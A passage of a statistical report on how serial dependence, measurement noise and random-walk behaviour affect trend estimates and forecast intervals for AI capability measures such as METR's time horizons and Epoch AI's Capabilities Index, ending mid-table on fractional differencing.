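Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did the most detailed statistical check of METR's data. They examined the curves that relate success to task length but did not test the trend over time. They found strong dependence between repeated attempts. When a model tried the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

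Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. When they allowed for this flat stretch, their estimates for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Frontier models passed through this range one after another in 2023 and 2024, so the choice of curve can move several neighbouring residuals together (own inference).

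### How much dependence could 13 results reveal?

The latest 13 ECI records have an estimated autocorrelation of 0.03, which is weak evidence against serial dependence. The usual standard error of an autocorrelation is 1/√n, or about 0.28 for 13 results, so the estimate is compatible with values from about −0.5 to 0.6.

The estimate is also too low on average, because fitting a line pushes neighbouring residuals towards opposite signs. If the true lag-1 autocorrelation is ρ and the results are evenly spaced, a standard approximation for the average estimate is

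ρ − (2 + 4ρ)/n

At ρ = 0 this formula gives the −2/n bias from earlier, and the bias grows with ρ. With 13 results and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the average estimate is only about 0.19. Using the formula to correct the observed 0.03 raises the estimate to about 0.26, but it also raises the standard error to about 0.4, so the corrected estimate is compatible with both no dependence and very strong dependence.

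With 13 evenly spaced records, a Durbin-Watson test at the 5% level would detect a true autocorrelation of 0.5 only about 40% of the time, and one of 0.7 about half the time. Even if the true autocorrelation were 0.5, a Durbin-Watson statistic of 1.90 or higher would appear about one time in four. Detecting an autocorrelation of 0.5 four times out of five would take about 30 records. At the recent average of one record every 53 days, another 17 would take about two and a half years, and the growth rate would have to stay the same throughout.

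Unit-root tests instead assume that shocks accumulate permanently, as in a random walk, and look for evidence that departures from the trend fade. The best-known version, the Dickey-Fuller test, estimates the fraction of a departure that remains one step later, subtracts 1 and divides by the standard error. With 13 results and a fitted trend, this statistic must be below about −3.9 to reject a random walk at the 5% level.

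Thirteen results are too few to meet that standard reliably. If departures from the trend disappeared by the next release, the statistic would average around −3.7, and the test would fail to reject a random walk about half the time. If half of each departure remained, the test would fail to reject it most of the time. Including the earlier records makes the problem worse, because a bend in the trend makes the test less likely to reject a random walk, even when departures around each segment fade quickly.

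## How does assuming independence distort an estimated trend?

Thirteen results are too few to rule out an autocorrelation of 0.5. With dependence that strong, the estimated growth rate would still be right on average, but ordinary regression would overstate its precision. For the 13 ECI records since September 2024, regression gives a slope of 14.2 points a year with a standard error of 0.63. If the true autocorrelation were 0.5, the standard error should be about 1.1. Figures without a named source are this report's own calculations, mostly from Epoch AI's published scores.

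### The effective number of observations

An average is the simplest case. Suppose n evenly spaced results scatter around a fixed level with variance σ², and the correlation between two departures k steps apart is ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.5, neighbours correlate at 0.5, results two steps apart at 0.25, and so on. The variance of their average is

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)ρᵏ]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. The 1 in the brackets comes from each result's own variance, and the sum comes from pairs of results. There are n − k pairs at distance k, and each pair counts twice. For independent results the sum is zero, which leaves the familiar σ²/n.

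In a long series, k/n is negligible at the short distances where ρᵏ still matters, and the powers of ρ add up to ρ/(1 − ρ). The brackets then simplify to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Since m independent results would have an average with variance σ²/m, the dependent results carry as much information as

m = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of observations. With ρ = 0.5 it is a third of n, so 13 records are worth 4.3 independent results. The full sum for n = 13 gives 4.8.

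More frequent releases don't necessarily add much information about the trend. Suppose the correlation between two departures halves for every 60 days between them. The 13 records then have an effective number of about four. Doubling the number of releases over the same 21 months would leave it at about four, because the results would be closer together and so more strongly correlated. Filling in a daily series between records wouldn't help either. Granger and Newbold (1974) similarly note in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that when neighbouring values in economic data are almost perfectly correlated, one more value in a sample of 20 adds very little information. More releases do reduce the effect of measurement error, to the extent that each brings a new, unrelated error.

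### From the average to the slope

A fitted slope is also a kind of average, with weights that depend on the dates. Its error is

b̂ − b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where b̂ is the estimated slope, b the true one and t̄ the average date. A result far from the average date has more influence than one near the middle. If two neighbouring results late in the series are both too high, both tilt the line upwards. If two neighbours early in the series are both too high, both tilt it downwards. In either case their errors reinforce each other, as they do in an average.

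In a long series, neighbouring results have almost the same weight in the slope estimate, so the variance of the slope grows by the same factor, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Granger and Newbold cite a formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall that leads to the same result. For two unrelated series with lag-1 autocorrelations φ and φ*, the variance of the correlation between them is about (1 + φφ*)/(1 − φφ*) divided by the number of observations. Evenly spaced dates behave like a series with φ* close to 1, so the factor becomes about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), where φ is the autocorrelation of the departures from the trend.

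In a series of 13 results, the weights differ noticeably between neighbours, so with ρ = 0.5 the variance of the slope grows by a factor of 2.1, instead of 3 as in a long series. The fitted line is also pulled towards any long run of high or low results, which makes the residuals smaller than the departures from the true trend. On average, regression would estimate the variance of those departures at only 74% of its true value. Together, these two effects make the reported standard error too small by a factor of 1.7, almost the same as in a long series.

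| Autocorrelation | Effective number of 13 results | Standard error too small by, long series | Standard error too small by, 13 results | Corrected standard error of the ECI slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 1.4 |

The second column uses the long-series formula, and the last two assume evenly spaced results. The usual 95% interval for the ECI slope runs from 12.8 to 15.6 points a year. With ρ = 0.5, it should run from roughly 11.8 to 16.5, and the usual interval would contain the true slope only about three-quarters of the time. Negative dependence would make the reported standard error too large.

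Serial dependence does not bias the estimated slope. If each departure averages zero at its date, the slope error given by the formula above also averages zero, however strongly the departures correlate. Granger and Newbold list the consequences as less efficient estimates, poorer forecasts and invalid significance tests.

The slope is unbiased only if the fitted trend has the right shape, though. If growth did change in 2024, the 13.6 points a year from a single line through all 18 ECI records is a mix of two rates, and adjusting the standard error would not correct it.

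The shape of the trend matters just as much for METR's series. The reanalysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits tasks, models and trend together. Assuming exponential growth, it gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, and a time horizon that reaches one month between March 2028 and May 2029. A curve that allows growth to accelerate fits the same data about as well and gives March 2027 to October 2028. Each date range depends on its curve being right, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

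### Fitting a line to a random walk

The most extreme case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a new shock, so every shock stays in the series permanently. Such a series can drift far in one direction without any underlying trend.

Granger and Newbold showed how badly regression can fail on such series. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. Analysts usually call a slope statistically significant when its t-statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, is beyond about 2 in either direction. If there is no relationship, this should happen in 5% of cases, but it happened in about three-quarters of the 100 simulations. The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5 when it should have been 0.8, so the standard errors were too small by a factor of about 5.6, and the threshold for significance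 should have been 11.2 instead of 2.

They also regressed a random walk on several unrelated ones. In 96% of simulations with five explanatory series, the test indicated a relationship that did not exist. The average R², corrected for the number of explanatory series, was 0.59. When they used step-to-step changes instead, the false positive rate fell to between 2% and 10%.

Fitting a trend line is like regressing one random walk on another, except that the date replaces the second walk. Nelson and Kang (1983) showed in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that fitting a line to a random walk with no trend gave an R² of about 0.44 however long the series was, so collecting more data did not expose the mistake. The residuals varied only about 14% as much as the original series, which makes a forecaster's data look much steadier than they were. The residuals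 also showed apparent cycles that came entirely from fitting the line.

Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the theory behind such simulations. They found that standard F tests, which compare how well two models fit, distinguish poorly between a trend and a random walk. The Durbin-Watson statistic is more informative, because neighbouring residuals stay close together when a line is fitted to a random walk. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's simulations with two random walks.

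Measurement error makes this warning sign weaker. Granger and Newbold repeated the exercise after adding independent noise to the random walks. This is a reasonable model of an AI capability that accumulates shocks and that a benchmark measures imperfectly. The average Durbin-Watson statistic rose to 0.73, but the test still found a false relationship 64% of the time.

Assuming independence can make the estimated rate of AI progress look more precise than it is, though the upward trend itself is not in question. If the 13 ECI records were a random walk around a steady average gain, ordinary regression would understate the standard error of the slope by a factor of about 4.1. Correcting for this would raise the standard error from 0.63 to 2.6 points a year, and the estimated slope of 14.2 would still be more than five standard errors above zero. But growth of 10 points a year and growth of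 18 would both be compatible with the data, and these rates imply very different forecasts.

### What METR's bootstrap covers

METR computes its intervals by resampling instead of using the textbook formula. This doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, because a bootstrap can only capture variation in whatever it redraws.

In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues resampled the tasks and attempts 10,000 times, which gave a doubling time of 212 days with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. METR says its intervals show how likely it would be to get the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks.

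All 10,000 draws include the same models, however. Suppose a new training method gave all the models released in 2025 a one-time boost. The boost would tilt the trend line even if METR measured those models perfectly, with thousands of tasks. Redrawing the tasks can't show what the trend would have been if the boost had been smaller or had come a year later. The interval therefore leaves out shocks that a whole generation of models shares, which are the most likely source of lasting dependence.

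Models share the errors that tasks introduce, so a bootstrap for the trend has to use the same redrawn tasks for every model. METR explains that it resamples tasks separately for each model when it computes intervals for individual horizons. That works for a single horizon, but a trend interval built from separate draws would treat shared errors as independent. The interval would be too wide for errors that move all models equally, because those errors don't change the slope, and too narrow for errors that affect only a few neighbouring models (own inference).

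Errors in the recorded length of tasks raise the same issue. METR's interval does not include them, but one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, reports that adding independent noise to the task lengths had little effect on the trend. Independent errors mostly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared error would not. The same author relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025. METR's larger suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them.

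The separate check in which Kwa and colleagues resampled models, to forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon, doesn't account for serial dependence either. The standard error that such a bootstrap gives for the slope is close to the square root of

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²eᵢ² / [Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]²

with residuals in place of the true departures. This formula contains each result's squared residual but no products of different residuals. Serial dependence affects the slope only through those products, so the bootstrap misses it completely. For the 13 ECI records, the formula gives 0.56, slightly less than the 0.63 from ordinary regression.

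Kwa and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty about the date came mostly from tasks and attempts, and less from the limited number of models. If successive models depend positively on one another, their check understated the models' contribution, perhaps by a factor of 1.7 or more. Tasks could still be the larger source, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

### Corrections and their limits

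Statisticians have several ways to correct for dependence, but all of them require estimating its strength from the same few results. With fewer than 20 results, these corrections often make little difference or even narrow the interval.

The Newey-West method keeps the ordinary slope but adds to its variance the products of nearby residuals, which the independence formula omits. It includes pairs up to a chosen distance and gives less weight to pairs further apart. With one lag, immediate neighbours get half weight. For 13 evenly spaced results with a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the variance of the slope should be 2.1 times its value under independence. Even if the forecaster knew the true correlations, the method would multiply the variance by only 1.4 with one lag and 1.6 with two.

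In practice the forecaster has only residuals, and the result can be worse. For the 13 ECI records, the method gives a standard error of 0.51 with one lag and 0.52 with two, both below the uncorrected 0.63. This drop comes mostly from the first two records, o1-mini and o1, which are on opposite sides of the trend line and far from the average date, so the product of their terms is large and negative.

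More data would not solve the problem if shocks accumulate. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, prove that Newey-West-type tests find a false trend in a random walk more and more often as the series grows. They also show that a related method can control the rate of false positives by including pairs of residuals separated by up to a fixed share of the series' length and using a higher threshold for significance. The proof for this method is for long series, so it offers little reassurance about 13 results.

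In generalised least squares, a forecaster who knows ρ subtracts ρ times the previous result from each result. This leaves independent departures from the trend, so ordinary regression works on the transformed data. If ρ is unknown, the Cochrane-Orcutt procedure estimates it from the residuals, transforms the data, refits the line and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues that a correction of this kind largely solves the problem Granger and Newbold described. In his simulations with two unrelated random walks of length 50, the correction cut the false positive rate from 67% to 9%. For series whose shocks fade, with an autocorrelation of 0.8, the rate fell from 34% to 6%. He adds that a competent analyst would notice the need for the correction, since more than 99% of the uncorrected regressions on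 random walks of length 50 had a Durbin-Watson statistic below 1.

His argument is weaker for AI results. His shortest series has 50 observations, and the correction worked less well on random walks with added noise, where the false positive rate remained at 17%. A more elaborate correction reduced it to 14%. Nelson and Kang also found that Cochrane-Orcutt only partly removed the false trends when the explanatory variable was time.

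The main obstacle is estimating ρ from only 13 results. Estimates from the residuals are much too low on average. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, the average estimate would widen the standard error by about a fifth, when it should widen by about 70%. The ECI records give an estimate of 0.03, so correcting with it changes almost nothing. A forecaster does better to assume several plausible values of ρ and report the slope's standard error for each, as in the table above. Generalised least squares can also make the correlation depend on the number of days between releases, which suits AI data because the gaps are uneven.

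Taking ρ = 1 means regressing on changes instead of levels. Granger and Newbold recommend doing both and comparing the results. One of their examples is a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply from 1947 to 1962, which has about as many observations as an AI series. The corrected R² was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes. For the ECI records, the two methods give similar results, since the total gain divided by the total time is 14.9 points a year, close to the fitted 14.2. But the 14.9 depends only on the first and last scores, so an error in either has a large effect.

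A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive residuals instead of single ones, which preserves their order within each run. With 13 results and blocks of four, there are ten overlapping blocks to draw from, and each new series joins three or four of them. About a quarter of the neighbouring pairs then fall across a join, where the procedure has removed the dependence. Longer blocks have fewer joins, but there are only six different blocks of eight, and they mostly contain the same results. Even before resampling, the residuals understate the dependence.

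A forecaster might cluster standard errors by developer, which allows any pattern of correlation within a company but assumes independence between companies. Researchers usually want dozens of clusters for this method, but the 13 ECI records come from only three developers, and ten are OpenAI's. Clustering gives a standard error of 0.16, a quarter of the uncorrected one.

Clustering standard errors by company can overstate the trend's precision here because one company accounts for most of the series. Ordinary regression forces the residuals, weighted by their distance from the average date, to sum to zero across the whole series. The dominant company's weighted sum is therefore usually small too, and because the standard error is calculated from these company sums, it comes out too small. Clustering also assumes that companies are independent of each other, which is doubtful because they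 share a chip supply and tests.

Leaving out one developer at a time is easier to interpret. The slope is 14.2 points a year without Google's records, 14.0 without Anthropic's, and 14.9 without OpenAI's, though only three records remain in that last case. The growth rate therefore doesn't seem to depend on any one company. A fuller check would rebuild the list of records after each removal, because some models that OpenAI's had beaten would then count as records.

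## Do departures from the trend fade or accumulate?

The standard error of a growth rate and the width of a forecast interval both depend on how long departures from the trend last. Suppose a new model scores three points above the ECI trend line. If departures fade, the forecast for the following year should stay the same. If they accumulate, the forecast should rise by three points, and the forecaster should expect more such shifts before the year ends.

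The fixed trend describes the first case:

yₜ = a + bt + eₜ

The random walk with drift describes the second:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average gain per period, like b in the fixed trend, and nₜ is a shock that stays in every later result. Adding up the steps from the beginning gives

yₜ = y₀ + μt + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ

The two models would give the same straight line if there were no shocks. Shocks make them differ in where a forecast starts and how fast its error grows.

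### How the error grows with the horizon

A forecaster who knew the true trend line would face the same uncertainty at every horizon, because only one departure separates the line from any future result. In practice the line is an estimate. If s² is the estimated variance of the departures, the variance of the forecast error is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

The 1 accounts for the new result's own departure from the trend, 1/n for error in the estimated level of the line, and the last term for error in the estimated slope. The last term grows with distance from the average date t̄, so the forecast error levels off only when there are enough data to estimate the slope well. For a forecast one year after the latest of the 13 ECI records, the three terms are 1, 0.08 and 0.91 (own calculation).

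In a random walk, the forecast starts from the latest result and adds the average gain for each of the τ periods ahead. The error then has two sources. Each future period adds an unpredictable shock with variance K², which contributes τK². The estimated drift is also uncertain. With m past changes its variance is K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which contributes τ²K²/m. The total is

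K² × (τ + τ²/m)

More data shrink the second term but not the first. Even if we knew the growth rate exactly, the variance after four years would be four times the variance after one.

### Evidence from 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and industrial chemicals. They started with 66 series of mostly yearly data and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many series had only 15 or 20 observations, too few for a useful unit-root test on any one of them. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that every technology follows the same kind of random walk, with its own drift and volatility, and pooled the forecast errors.

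They used hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made only from earlier data. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated volatility to put all the technologies on a common scale. A volatility estimated from five changes is unreliable, and allowing for this doubles the expected square of the scaled error, to 2.4 after one year, 20 after five and 200 after 20.

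Many of these forecasts share data, so their errors are not independent. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole data set many times under each version of the model and made the same forecasts on the simulated series. They checked whether the real errors were within the range of the simulated ones.

The errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, so Farmer and Lafond saw no need to add long memory. At every horizon, however, a random walk with independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let neighbouring changes be related:

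yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

In this model, a shock v changes the cost by v in its own year and by a further θv in the next. With θ = 0, the model is an ordinary random walk. A positive θ means that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With θ = 0.63, the model reproduced the errors well across all horizons, although the real errors at one and two years were slightly larger than predicted.

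Estimating θ directly from the cost series gave a much lower value. Farmer and Lafond fitted θ separately for 53 technologies, with estimates ranging from −1 to 1, and set aside eight as likely outliers because their estimates were at those limits. The other 45 averaged 0.27, and 35 of them were positive. A weighted average gave 0.25, but their test of the error distribution rejected that value, with p-values between 0.1% and 1%.

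Part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 comes from how weakly the size of the errors depends on θ. Over long horizons, correlated shocks multiply the squared error by

(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

compared with independent shocks of the same yearly size. This is 1.47 for θ = 0.25, 1.90 for θ = 0.63 and 2 for θ = 1 (own calculation). Squared errors only 29% larger are therefore enough to move the matched value from 0.25 to 0.63. Anything else that makes forecasts worse will push it up too. Some of the series contain structural breaks, which the model leaves out, and a forecast made just before a break will have a large error whatever the correlation between neighbouring years. The matched value probably includes some of this (own inference).

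The lower value of θ, which was estimated directly, also has problems. Farmer and Lafond warn that series this short give poor estimates of θ and that averaging across technologies may not fix them. Many of their observations are also yearly averages, and averaging over time can create autocorrelation on its own. If costs follow a continuous random walk with independent shocks, yearly averaging gives neighbouring changes a correlation of 0.25, equivalent to a θ of about 0.27 (own calculation). Yearly averaging could therefore account for the entire direct estimate.

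Farmer and Lafond think it likely that θ differs between technologies and that using a single value misspecifies the model. They chose 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, so the match is not an independent test. Their evidence for any particular θ is weaker than their evidence that errors grow with the forecast horizon and that assuming independent shocks makes the intervals too narrow.

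They also argue that the random walk forecasts better than a fitted trend line, particularly at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues used trend lines on a similar data set in 2013, and their short-term forecasts were less accurate on average. A fitted line can be far from the latest known cost, while a random walk starts from it. But the advantage depends on how accurate the latest observation is, and a benchmark score may be a worse starting point than a market price.

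Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes. Forecast errors fell as the windows lengthened, roughly as they would if each technology's growth rate were constant. This favours using all the data in a short AI series unless there is good reason to think the growth rate has changed. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. A typical yearly shock was about three-quarters as large as the average yearly improvement, and this relationship accounted for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies.

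### Two forecasts for June 2027

The two models give similar central forecasts for the ECI but very different intervals. Unless a source is named, the ECI figures from here on were calculated for this report from the 13 records set between September 2024 and June 2026.

The fixed trend rises by 14.2 points a year and reaches 176.1 on 9 June 2027, one year after the last of these records. The records scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.16 points. The standard error of the forecast increases to 1.63 points when uncertainty in the line's level and slope is included, which gives a 95% interval of 172.5 to 179.7.

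The random walk uses the average gain between the first and last records, which is 14.9 points a year. Adding one year's gain to the last score gives a forecast of 177.3. Because the gaps between releases vary, the variance of each shock has to be proportional to the number of days it covers. On that basis, the 12 steps give a standard deviation of 4.6 points for shocks over a full year. The τ + τ²/m formula, with days in place of periods, then gives a forecast standard error of 5.8 points and a 95% interval from 164.6 to 190.0.

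When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the time horizon at the top of the fixed-trend interval is about 2.7 times as long as the one at the bottom. For the random walk, the ratio is more than 30.

Epoch AI publishes its own 90% interval for the next record. It refits the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter of the records around each line. The interval widens from 8.0 points on 9 June 2026 to 10.1 points on 1 January 2027. It is still a fixed-trend interval, because each refit treats departures from the trend as independent, but unlike a single regression it includes uncertainty about the scores themselves. A 90% random-walk interval for 1 January 2027 would be 14.3 points wide.

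Even under the random walk, the ECI's progress looks steadier than that of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. The ECI's yearly shock is 31% of its yearly gain, compared with about three-quarters in their data. But the ECI records cover only 21 months and begin just after a probable change in the growth rate, while many of the cost series cover decades and include such changes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how steady AI progress will be over a longer period.

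### Noise that looks like shocks

The random walk probably overstates the spread, because it treats every error in a score as a permanent change in capability. Measurement error makes successive changes in score negatively correlated. The correlation would be zero in a pure random walk, and −0.5 if capability followed a straight line and only the scores were noisy.

The ECI steps look much more like noise. Seven of the 12 steps are above the average gain and five are below it, and consecutive steps fall on opposite sides of the average in nine of 11 cases. Random order would produce at least that many switches about 5% of the time. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the steps is −0.57, or −0.52 after adjusting for the different gaps between releases. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found a positive correlation between yearly changes in cost.

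Noise also inflates the estimated shocks most when releases are close together. The step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, released only 16 days later, is about as large as the uncertainty in each score. Under a random walk, a step that size in so short a time implies an exceptionally large shock, and it accounts for 31% of the estimated shock variance.

Noise could account for the whole estimate. Suppose capability had followed the fitted line exactly, with no lasting shocks, and the scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.16 points. Fitting a random walk to those scores would typically give a yearly shock of about 5.1 points, slightly more than the 4.6 from the real data.

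### Separating noise from lasting shocks

A state-space model avoids having to choose between the two extremes. It treats the true capability c as hidden and uses one equation for the score and another for the capability:

yᵢ = cᵢ + eᵢ

cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + μΔᵢ + wᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the time since the previous record, eᵢ is a temporary departure with variance r², and wᵢ is a lasting shock with variance q²Δᵢ. If q is zero, capability follows a straight line and the model is a fixed trend. If r is zero, the scores match capability exactly and the model is a random walk with drift.

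The two kinds of error differ in how they affect gains over longer periods. The variance of a gain over time Δ is

2r² + q²Δ

Noise in the first and last scores adds 2r² to the variance of the gain between them, however far apart they are, while lasting shocks add more as the gap grows. In the ECI data, the squared difference between an actual gain and the average gain averages 2.4 over one step and 3.1 over four steps. Noise alone would give about the same value for both, while a random walk would give a value about three times as large over four steps as over one, after allowing for the estimated drift. The data are therefore closer to what noise alone would produce, but there may also be some lasting shocks.

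To estimate r and q, a forecaster usually runs a Kalman filter, a procedure that updates the estimate of the hidden capability after each result. It forecasts the next score, compares the forecast with the actual score, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that score. The fraction is

G = P/(P + r²)

where P is the variance of the capability forecast. Noisier scores move the estimate less. Running the filter with different values of r and q gives a different series of forecast errors each time, and the forecaster chooses the values that make the actual series most probable.

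For the 13 records, the best fit has temporary departures with a standard deviation of 0.9 points and lasting shocks with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over a year. The pure random walk gave a much larger figure for the lasting shocks, 4.6 points. The best fit's forecast for 9 June 2027 is 177, with a 95% interval from 171 to 183. The estimate includes lasting shocks because the residuals also contain a slower movement. Three of the four records from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex are below the trend line, and the last three in the series are all above it.

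These estimates are very uncertain. The data are 1.7 times as probable under the best fit as under the fixed trend, and 5.7 times as probable as under the pure random walk. The factor of 1.7 is no real evidence for lasting shocks, because the fitted model has an extra parameter to adjust. The 13 records are therefore evidence against a pure random walk, though not decisive, and are not enough to distinguish a fixed trend from a mixture.

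### Forecasts against later scores

Later results provide a better test, because none of the models used them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI's page on the model listed its score as 167 that month. By late November the highest score on the index was 173, according to *GPT-5.2*, Epoch AI's page on an earlier model, which also shows the best result so far.

The score of 173 may belong to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Another candidate is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which beat the original GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The table uses 17 November as the release date. An earlier date would put the score further above every forecast.

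| Model (95% interval) | 3 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 9 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | 165 (162–168) | 168 (165–171) | 176 (173–180) |
| Noise and lasting shocks | 166 (163–169) | 169 (165–173) | 177 (171–183) |
| Random walk with drift | 166 (161–171) | 169 (162–177) | 177 (165–190) |
| Best score | 167 | 173 | |

GPT-6 Astra is inside all three intervals, so it barely helps to choose between them. The score of 173 is more informative because it is outside the fixed trend's interval (4.8 points above the trend), at the upper edge of the mixture's, and well inside the random walk's. It is also inside Epoch AI's wider 90% interval, which reached about 174 in mid-November.

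Taken at face value, a score of 173 is about 15 times as probable under the random walk as under the fixed trend. The 13 earlier records favoured the fixed trend by a factor of 3.4, so with this result included, the data favour the random walk over the fixed trend. The mixture still fits all 14 results best, but it is only about 2.5 times as probable as the random walk.

Part of the jump comes from a change in the index, though. Epoch AI now gives GPT-5.2 a score of 155, up from 153.3 in September. Of three other models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 has gained about two points and GPT-5 Pro 0.7, while Gemini 3 Pro has hardly moved. The four models gained 1.1 points on average. If the change also raised the record holder's score by 1.1 points, that score would be about 172 on the September scale. It would still be just above the fixed trend's interval, but the random walk's advantage would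 fall from a factor of 15 to about five.

Four models from late 2025 are weak evidence of how much the revision changed the scores of the best models of late 2026. Refitting all three forecasts to a complete set of revised scores would be better than mixing scores from two editions. A faster growth rate since mid-2026 could also have produced the 173 without the lasting shocks of a random walk.

### Limits with so few records

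The state-space model assumes that each measurement error is independent of the next. If several neighbouring scores share an error, the model will count it as a change in capability that lasted only a few releases. The ECI probably has shared errors. Epoch AI's intervals imply standard errors between 0.9 and 2.0 points for 12 of the 13 records, yet the records scatter around their trend by only 1.2 points. If the errors were that large and mostly independent, the scatter should be larger.

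GPT-5 has no interval because it anchors the scale, and the intervals for the 2026 records are mostly wider than those for models close to GPT-5. Much of the error is therefore probably shared across models (own inference). An error in how the index stretches the scale above 150 would move all the recent scores in the same direction, and the filter could not distinguish this from faster or slower growth using the scores alone.

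Temporary departures can also be real differences in capability, not just measurement errors. A model might be unusually capable because of a training choice that its successor doesn't repeat. That advantage disappears at the next release, so the statistical model includes it in e, along with errors in the score. This doesn't matter for forecasting the next ECI score, but it does matter for estimating how capable the current best model is, because that model's capability would be above the estimated c.

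More benchmarks for the same models would help separate measurement error from other departures from the trend. Epoch AI could estimate a model's score twice, once from each half of its benchmarks, and the difference would show how large the measurement error is without using the trend. The forecaster would then use the sequence of releases to estimate only the lasting shocks and the remaining temporary departures. This method would still miss errors common to both halves, such as a shared mistake in the scale.

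Some departures may last for several releases and then fade. A third component could represent them, but its size and rate of decay would add two parameters to a model that already has four. The 13 records can't reliably determine even the ratio of noise to lasting shocks, which strongly affects the width of the forecast interval. For June 2027, the 95% interval is 7 points wide if the model assumes no lasting shocks and 25 points wide if it assumes no noise, while the central forecast changes by just over one point.

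## Does AI progress show long memory?

The available data series on AI capability are too short to show whether progress has long memory. The usual estimators need hundreds or thousands of results, and the AI series have fewer than 20 records each. A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no published estimate of long memory in METR's time horizons, the ECI or any other measure of AI capability. The search did not cover longer computing records, such as the ratings of chess engines.

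Long memory still matters to a forecaster because a departure from the trend can fade so slowly that it affects results many releases later. In the statistical models described so far, departures either fade within a few releases or are permanent. If the gains between releases have long memory, forecast errors grow faster than in a random walk.

### Autocorrelations that fade slowly

Ordinary short-lived dependence shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the autocorrelation is 0.43 at lag 1, it is 0.18 at lag 2, 0.014 at lag 5 and 0.0002 at lag 10. In a series with long memory, the autocorrelation at a large distance k instead follows a power of k:

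ρ(k) ≈ c × k²ᵈ⁻¹, with d between 0 and 0.5

With d = 0.3, the autocorrelation of the simplest model of this kind also starts at 0.43, but it is still 0.23 at lag 5, 0.17 at lag 10 and 0.07 at lag 100 (own calculation). The short-lived autocorrelations never add up to more than 0.75, however many lags we include. The sum of the slowly fading ones grows without limit, and this unlimited growth defines long memory.

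Many researchers report the Hurst exponent, H, instead of d. It takes its name from Harold Edwin Hurst, an engineer who worked in Egypt. For a series with a stable average and spread,

H = d + ½

so H is 0.5 without long memory and approaches 1 as dependence becomes more persistent. The variance of the sum of n results grows in proportion to n²ᴴ. Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, use this growth as their definition.

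In 1980, the economist Clive Granger showed that the sum of many series can have long memory even though each has only short-lived dependence, provided that the dependence fades very slowly in some of them. Frontier capability combines chips, data, staff and algorithms, and shocks to these probably fade at different rates, so AI progress could have long memory for the same reason (own inference).

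### Fractional differencing

Ordinary differencing replaces each value with its change from the value before, which turns a random walk into independent shocks. Fractional differencing is a milder version that subtracts a shrinking share of every earlier value. Granger and Hyung (1999), in *Occasional Structural Breaks and Long Memory*, give the rule for the weights. The current value has weight π₀ = 1, and the weight on the value j steps back is

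πⱼ = πⱼ₋₁ × (j − 1 − d)/j

| Steps back | d = 0, no differencing | d = 0.3 | d = 1, ordinary differencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.300 | −1 |
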